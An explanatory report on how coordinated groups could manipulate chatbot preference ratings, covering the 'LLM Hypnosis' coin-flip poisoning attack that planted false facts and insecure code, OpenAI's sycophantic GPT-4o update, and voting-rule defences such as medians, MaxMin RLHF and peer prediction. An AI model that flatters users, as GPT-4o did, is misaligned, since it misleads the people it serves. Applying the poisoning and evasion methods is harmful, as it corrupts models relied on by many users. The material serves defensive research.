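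### What one chatbot user can teach a model

Ratings from a chatbot's users can change the model itself, whereas a leaderboard ranks finished models. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could plant a false claim through these ratings. Because the user cannot write the model's answers, they ask the model to flip a coin and give a false statement on heads and a true one on tails. The user then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one.

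In one experiment, the false statement described an invented animal called a wag. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

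The result did not depend on disagreement, because wags are another subject that none of the ordinary ratings covered. A second experiment, with false financial news, also suggested that the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. When the researchers mixed 100 false ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of tests, compared with 34% without any false ratings.

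The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The model did not repeat the false claims about wags or finance in open answers, even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. In an early test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, 16% of answers contained false claims. The attack also worked less well with DPO than with the main training method, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the reported effect was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers.

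The attacker could teach the model bad habits more easily than false facts. In another experiment, the attacker upvoted code that skipped a security check when connecting to a financial website. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were upvotes of this kind, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overturning what it has learned.

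The researchers did not attack a commercial chatbot. GPT-5 followed the coin-flip instruction, giving the false statement 43% of the time, but they could not train it on the ratings. A company might also notice 200 similar prompts from one account, or count them only once. The experiment shows what such ratings can do if they reach training, but it did not measure how often they would.

### The GPT-4o update

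OpenAI has used user ratings to train ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

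OpenAI considered the ratings only part of the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. User ratings probably strengthened the effect, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

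If OpenAI's explanation is right, this happened because many unconnected users mildly preferred agreeable answers, and their ratings pushed in the same direction. That would make the cause closer to agreement than to disagreement. Nobody has suggested that an organised group caused it. OpenAI has not published how many users rated responses or how divided they were, so we can't use the episode to estimate how large a coordinated group would have to be.

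OpenAI's update shows that ordinary checks can miss an unwanted change that came partly from ratings. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. If a coordinated group promoted answers that also pleased most users, the resulting change could pass the same checks.

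### Why the lack of confirmed cases proves little

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that a coordinated group has manipulated the preference data of a deployed AI model. The closest cases are simulations, an award unrelated to AI, and a flawed update that no organised group caused.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that manipulation is absent, because outsiders have little means of looking for it. The Hugo slates were easy to find because their organisers published them on blogs, and researchers later obtained the ballots. X publishes the ratings from Community Notes, but AI companies seldom publish their users' ratings, and outsiders cannot tell which ratings a company used in training. A group that wanted to influence a chatbot would also have good reason to keep its plan secret.

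Companies may not recognize manipulation in their own data, because false ratings can look like sincere ones. If they do find some, they might prefer to fix it quietly, because announcing it could embarrass them and help other attackers.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that manipulation has occurred. If the public would hear of such manipulation only 5% of the time, hearing no report should lower that estimate only to about 49%. If the public would hear of it 80% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The 5% and 80% are invented, and the true figure probably depends on the kind of manipulation. OpenAI recognized the broad change in GPT-4o's behavior within days, but a slight bias in answers about one drug company or one religion might affect too few conversations for anyone to notice.

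## What different ways of collecting and combining feedback can prevent

A developer could stop organised groups from tipping close votes by deleting every pair of responses on which labelers disagree, but the model would then learn nothing about the subjects on which people differ. The developer can instead keep those pairs and change how labelers give their judgments and how training combines them. Some rules limit a group's influence to roughly its share of the votes. Each rule has a drawback, and many defences against one dishonest labeler do little against people who coordinate their lies.

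### Why most voting rules sometimes reward a lie

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. At least one of these statements is true of any such rule:

- One particular voter always decides the winner.
- Only two options can ever win.
- In some situation, a voter can get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

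When labelers choose between two responses by majority vote, honest voting is always the best strategy. But a trained chatbot selects from many possible responses, so the theorem is still relevant.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied it to reward learning. In their model, k labelers each judge n pairs of responses. Each labeler values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants the chatbot that gives labelers the highest average value. A dishonest labeler judges the pairs using weights other than their own. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by doing this, whatever the others report.

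Existing methods fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, one labeler cares only about a feature we can call warmth, and another cares only about accuracy. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on accuracy. If both labelers report honestly, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like warmth, their reported value for A drops to 0 and A's total falls to 0.5. B then wins, and the first labeler's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

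One liar can also do far more damage. Suppose k − 1 honest labelers all prefer A, but each with only 1/(k − 1) of the maximum strength the method allows. The last labeler gains very slightly from B and falsely reports a maximum-strength preference for a feature of B that nobody values. This report narrowly outweighs the honest preferences combined, so B wins and almost all the possible benefit is lost.

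The honest labelers in this example agree completely, so the liar would lose a simple vote by k − 1 to one. The damage comes from adding up the strength of preferences instead of counting people, not from a close split.

### The cost of making honesty the best policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. With 100 labelers, that is at most 1%.

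The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof learning method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to follow one labeler or choose between two fixed responses. The two fixed responses might be worth almost nothing to everyone. Following one labeler is nearly as bad if the other k − 1 all want that labeler's second choice. The labeler's favorite would then have a total value of about 1, compared with about k for the response the others want.

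Using chance does not avoid the problem. Gibbard later proved that a randomized strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules that either depend on a single labeler or choose between two fixed responses. Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favorite worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth almost 1, and see almost no value in any other response. Following a random labeler produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce almost 100. A rule that chooses between two fixed responses could include this compromise, but if there are many possible compromises, the lottery will seldom pick the right one.

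The result depends on labelers having opposed preferences. If all 100 labelers had the same favorite, the developer could please everyone by following any one of them. When their favorites conflict, the developer needs to find a compromise, and a method for finding one gives labelers a reason to misstate how much they would dislike each possible compromise.

### Answering in proportion to the votes

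The 1/k limit covers every possible set of preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a narrower case, in which a deployed model makes a series of choices between two options and people value options by a weighted sum of features. Two simple rules are then strategyproof. One holds a separate vote on each question, and the other, a random dictatorship, answers each question as a randomly chosen labeler would. The developer does not need to run a lottery, because a single model whose answers vary can produce the same average benefit for each person.

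Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is equivalent on average to following a labeler chosen at random, provided the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. If labelers also never make mistakes, pooled RLHF is strategyproof.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooled training can reward false labels, but they studied how a reward model ranks many responses. The newer result concerns a model that chooses between two options in proportion to the votes. A chatbot trained to seek high scores may not choose this way, since strong optimization can turn a 52/48 preference into an 83/17 split in its behavior.

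If a chatbot did give each response in proportion to the share of labelers who chose it, a coordinated group would gain no extra power from a close split. The six coordinated labelers in the case of the grieving user would make the religious reply only about three percentage points more common. But if 1% of labelers chose a dangerous response, the chatbot would give that response 1% of the time.

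Random dictatorship can also lose almost all the possible benefit when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four real datasets on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The losses were smaller in datasets where the average majority was larger, so this protection loses more of the benefit when people disagree more.

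A coordinated group can manipulate even a strategyproof rule, because strategyproofness only guarantees that no one gains by lying alone. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote separately on whether a chatbot should give religious replies and whether it should make jokes. Ana badly wants religious replies and would slightly prefer no jokes. Ben badly wants jokes and would slightly prefer secular replies. Cleo wants secular replies and no jokes. If all three vote honestly, secular replies and no jokes each win 2 to 1. But if Ana votes for jokes and Ben votes for religious replies, both of those win, and Ana and Ben each gain more than they lose. Neither could have gained by lying alone. The same trade would help them under a random dictatorship.

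### The mean and the median

A developer who asks for numerical ratings instead of choices has to decide how to combine them. Suppose honest labelers rate how religious a reply should be, and 52% say −1 while 48% say +1. A group making up 10% of all labelers then reports +1. The mean rises by only 0.10, from −0.04 to about 0.06. The median jumps from −1 to +1, because the group turns the labelers reporting +1 from a narrow minority into a narrow majority.

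Suppose honest ratings are spread evenly between −0.1 and +0.1, and the scale allows much larger numbers. If the group reports +10, the mean rises by 1.00. The median rises by only about 0.01, because it depends on how many ratings lie above it, not how far above.

The table adds a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest 10% of ratings before averaging.

| Honest ratings | Group's report | Change in mean | Change in median | Change in trimmed mean |
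|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% at −1, 48% at +1 | +1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| Evenly spread from −0.1 to +0.1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Evenly spread from −0.1 to +0.1 | +10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The median works well when honest people roughly agree and liars can exaggerate without limit, but poorly when honest people form two camps of similar size. On a short rating scale the mean is fairly safe, because the scale limits exaggeration. The trimmed mean does well in all three rows, but the developer has to guess how much to trim. If the group made up 12% of labelers and reported +10, the trimmed mean would rise by about 0.26. Trimming also discards ratings from sincere people with unusual views.

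Similar trade-offs appear when a server averages gradients from participants, some of whom have false labels. Peng and colleagues compared error bounds for the case where honest participants differ so much that false labels shift gradients about as far as honest differences do. When a share δ of participants is poisoned, the plain mean has a squared error of order δ² times the square of the spread among honest gradients. The bound for the trimmed mean also includes a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when δ is 10% and 25 when δ is 40%.

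### A median of reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues used a median to design a method that is approximately strategyproof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed labels most probable.) The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that person's labels alone.
2. Surround each estimate with a range of weights that the labels could also support.
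3. Choose one set of weights from each labeler's range and take the median for each feature. Consider every median that such choices can produce.
4. Select the chatbot that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

A labeler who exaggerates gains little, because moving further out on the same side of the median does not change it. With d features and n labels per person, the most anyone can gain by lying is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a measure of how well that person's pairs cover the possible features. Halving this limit requires four times as many labels from each person.

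If everyone reports honestly, the loss compared with the best possible chatbot is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic terms and the coverage measure. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to supply 100 times as many labels to keep the second term from growing, or 1,000 times as many in total. This is an upper limit, and the method may need much less data in practice.

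The guarantees require strong assumptions. Labelers must value responses by a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to adjust the chatbot's average level of each feature independently. Real features are often linked. For example, longer answers usually contain more detail. The pairs of responses each labeler compares must also vary enough in every feature.

The proof of the second guarantee relies on a lemma stating that the median of labelers' weights approaches their mean as the number of labelers grows. This is true when opinions are symmetric, but not always. Suppose 52% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.2 and 48% give it +1. The mean is about 0.38, so the chatbot with the highest average value would have more of the feature, but the median is −0.2, so the method would produce a chatbot with less of it, however many labelers took part. The guarantee therefore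 fails in some of the cases where honest people are most divided.

It also does not cover groups. Under the method's assumptions, and with precise estimates, the chatbot's level of each feature depends only on whether the median weight is positive or negative, so labelers in effect decide each feature by majority vote. If they split 52/48, a group needs only about 4% of them to reverse the result.

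*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites a classical result about taking the median in one dimension: no group can benefit all its members by misreporting if each person wants an outcome as close as possible to their own ideal. This removes the reason to lie, but a campaign can still move the median by recruiting sincere supporters.

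### Rules that protect minorities

A developer may want small groups to have more influence than their numbers would give them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for this. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each labeler to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the labelers assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and retraining. It then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

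GPT-4 simulated the labelers in the larger experiments. A single reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time when two groups were equally large, but only 42.0% of the time when the other group was ten times as large. After ordinary RLHF on data that represented the groups equally, the chatbot beat the original model in 56.0% of comparisons by one group's standards and 52.0% by the other's. MaxMin training raised these rates to 57.5% and 60.0%.

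A coordinated group that poses as a minority gets the same protection as a real one. Suppose two large camps each score response A at 60 and response B at 40. A third group, with 1% of labelers, reports scores of 0 for A and 40 for B. The method chooses the response with the higher lowest score, so it picks B and leaves 99% of labelers worse off. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a single labeler can gain in the same way, by exaggerating how badly a response would serve them.

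The group would first have to get a reward model of its own. The developer fixes the number of models in advance, and Chakraborty and colleagues used two. With two models, a group of 1% would probably join whichever camp its labels resembled more, where its votes would have little effect.

Giving groups equal weight has a similar effect. Suppose 94 of 100 labelers belong to a majority and five to a minority, and one manipulator joins the minority. If each side gets half the total weight, the manipulator has one-sixth of the minority's half, or 8.3% of all influence instead of 1%. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found this weakness in classifiers that must have equal error rates across groups. The stricter the requirement, the more a poisoning attack reduced accuracy. Attackers did the most harm by adding examples to the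 smallest group, with the label that was rarest there. This worked even when they could only select genuine examples and not change their labels.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a guaranteed minimum, such as a rule that nobody should be worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Meeting this minimum is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the data on chatbot responses, a small number of people who needed this protection accounted for the loss to everyone else. A lobby that could fake severe harm would therefore have much to gain.

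Training a separate chatbot for each group of labelers would contain some of the damage, since false labels would mostly affect the group that supplied them. However, smaller groups are easier to infiltrate. If coordinated manipulators made up 1% of all labelers and joined a group containing 10% of all labelers, all honest, they would make up about 9% of the resulting group. The groups' chatbots may also share part of a model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improves personal reward models by learning a common set of features from everyone's labels, so false labels can affect other users.

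*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests modelling people's differences explicitly so that attackers cannot exploit an average. This may help against a group of attackers too small to get its own model, but a larger group could do better than it would under an average.

### Bridging for reward models

MaxMin training can also be a form of bridging. A developer could train one reward model for each of two opposed camps and score each response by the lower of the two models' ratings. As on Community Notes, neither camp could then promote a response alone, but a group inside one camp could still block a response that both camps liked.

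Blocking may do more harm with chatbots than on X. When Community Notes blocks a note, X doesn't publish it, but a chatbot has to give some response. Blocking the best response promotes the second best, so a group that can only block may still be able to choose the answer by rejecting every response it likes less.

The tests on Community Notes are therefore only a rough guide to how a bridging reward model would perform under attack. Chakraborty and colleagues raise a different concern, that consensus-based methods may underrepresent marginalized groups. A response that matters a great deal to a small community may never win approval from both large camps.

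### Paying for honest answers

Payments can discourage labelers from lying. Park and colleagues ask labelers for the probability they would assign to each answer, instead of a single choice, then charge each labeler an amount designed to make honest reporting the best strategy. They assume that labelers want the combined opinion to be close to their own but also care about money.

The best-known charge of this type makes each person pay for the harm their report does to others. It works against a single liar but can fail against two. Suppose honest labelers value response A at a total of $100 more than B, and two colluders each claim that B is worth $101 more to them. B wins, and it would still win if either colluder were removed, because the other's claim would be enough. Since neither report changes the result on its own, neither colluder pays anything.

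Labelers may also refuse to pay for the right to give feedback, so many schemes pay them instead. Peer prediction rewards labelers according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it can work without knowing the correct answer. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that even when honesty earns the highest average score, people may still be tempted to lie if bonuses do not rise in proportion to scores. They found that no existing scheme avoids this problem without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are two possible answers.

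Schemes that pay labelers based on how their answers compare with other people's are vulnerable to coordination, because members of a group can agree on their answers beforehand. The simplest version pays two labelers when their answers match. If the developer pairs people at random and the group makes up 6% of labelers, a member is paired with another member only about 6% of the time, but this rises to half the time on a subject where the group supplies half the labels. Paying for matches also penalizes honest minorities. Someone whose view is shared by 10% of people would match a random partner far more often by reporting the majority's view.

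Payment can also depend on questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 90 annotators and a bonus, worth half the base fee, for those who answered every hidden test question correctly. Test questions that looked like ordinary comparisons identified careful annotators better than artificial ones did. The experimenters deliberately avoided contested subjects by choosing comparisons on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. A member of a religious lobby could therefore answer every test question honestly and collect the bonus while lying only about religion.

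*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies a similar idea to unpaid users. It shows them responses from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's responses. A patient manipulator could pass this test too.

Hao and Duan reward labelers with influence instead of money, giving more weight to people whose earlier reports proved accurate. They proved that honest reporting is then the best strategy. Over T rounds, the method's total error compared with relying on the most accurate person grows in proportion to √T, while the error of a median can grow in proportion to T. But the method has to check the truth after each round. In their example, a navigation app can later compare drivers' reports with data from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. That kind of check isn't available for questions such as whether a grieving user should get a religious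 reply.

### Training that expects false labels

A developer can also assume that some labels are false and train accordingly. Yang, Lyu and colleagues note in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that earlier robust methods for fixed datasets mostly assume nobody chose the errors to mislead the model. They study a system that keeps collecting new comparisons while an attacker intercepts and changes some of the answers. Their attack makes every behavior except the target look worthless. The attacker has to change few answers because the system soon settles on the target behavior and stops collecting comparisons of the others.

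One defence raises the estimated reward of each behavior by an amount that depends on how many answers the attacker could have changed, so the system keeps trying behaviors that false labels may have made look bad. It provably still finds the best behavior if the attacker can change only a limited number of answers, and provably behaves like the ordinary method if the developer expects no attack. But the developer has to know that limit, and trying apparently bad behaviors could be risky for a public chatbot. The proof also assumes that all honest answers come from a single underlying reward, so it does not cover labelers with conflicting values.

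A simpler safeguard would treat narrow results as ties. If a group supplies at most a share α of the votes on a pair, and no more than half of honest labelers prefer a response, the group can raise that response's share of the total vote to at most (1 + α)/2. When α is 5%, this limit is 52.5%. A developer who learned preferences only from larger majorities would keep the disagreement in the data. The group could not reverse an honest preference, though it could still turn a narrow honest lead into a tie. The developer would also ignore some real majorities and would need enough votes per pair to measure such small differences.

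### Who labels what

All these methods work better if the group casts few of the votes on the prompts it targets. Suppose a group supplies 1% of all labels but can put them all on prompts that receive 5% of honest labels. For every 100 labels, the group gives one to these prompts and honest labelers give 4.95, so the group's share there is 1/5.95, or about 17%.

| Share of honest labels on the targeted prompts | Group's share of labels there | Largest honest majority it can overturn |
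|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 52.5% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 60.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% | Any |

Random assignment would keep the group near the first row, whatever subject it cared about. It protects both contested subjects and rare ones, so it may be the most useful single measure. But developers would lose much of what makes ordinary feedback cheap and relevant. Chatbot users choose their own prompts, and a company that asked random users to judge unfamiliar conversations would get many refusals and some careless answers. Random assignment also sends medical questions to people who know nothing about medicine. Developers could avoid this by drawing at random from a smaller pool of experts, but a group might find that pool easier to infiltrate.

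Collecting several labels per prompt mainly helps when honest people agree. Suppose they all agree and a coordinated group supplies 1% of the labels, assigned at random. With one label per prompt, 1% of prompts get a false label. With five labels and a majority vote, the group decides only about one prompt in 100,000. If honest people split 52/48, the extra labels do little to reduce the group's influence, although the developer can see from them that the pair is close. Collecting five labels per prompt also means that a budget of 100,000 labels covers 20,000 prompts instead of 100,000, which leaves more subjects with no honest labels.

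A cap on the number of labels per person prevents a few people from dominating the data. Three of the crowdworkers who supplied most of Anthropic's 2022 data could have controlled about 12% of it. If each person could supply at most 0.1% of the labels, three people could control only 0.3%, but the developer would have to train and supervise at least 1,000 labelers instead of a few dozen.

A cap does little if one person can open many accounts, so it needs the kind of identity check that El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend. But such checks may drive away honest users who don't want a company to link their names to their views on religion or politics.

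If a developer records who supplied each label, it can compare labelers' histories, or delete a group's labels and retrain if it discovers the group a year later. It can do neither with pooled, anonymous data. A random identifier for each labeler would serve most of these purposes without a name, but a long enough history of someone's opinions can reveal who they are.

Caps also make these records less informative. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, a cap of 0.1% leaves at most 100 labels per person, often on unrelated subjects. That may be too few to distinguish planned manipulation from sincere opinion, or to estimate each person's weights accurately enough for the Pessimistic Median. A developer who relaxes the cap gets longer records but gives each labeler more influence over the result.
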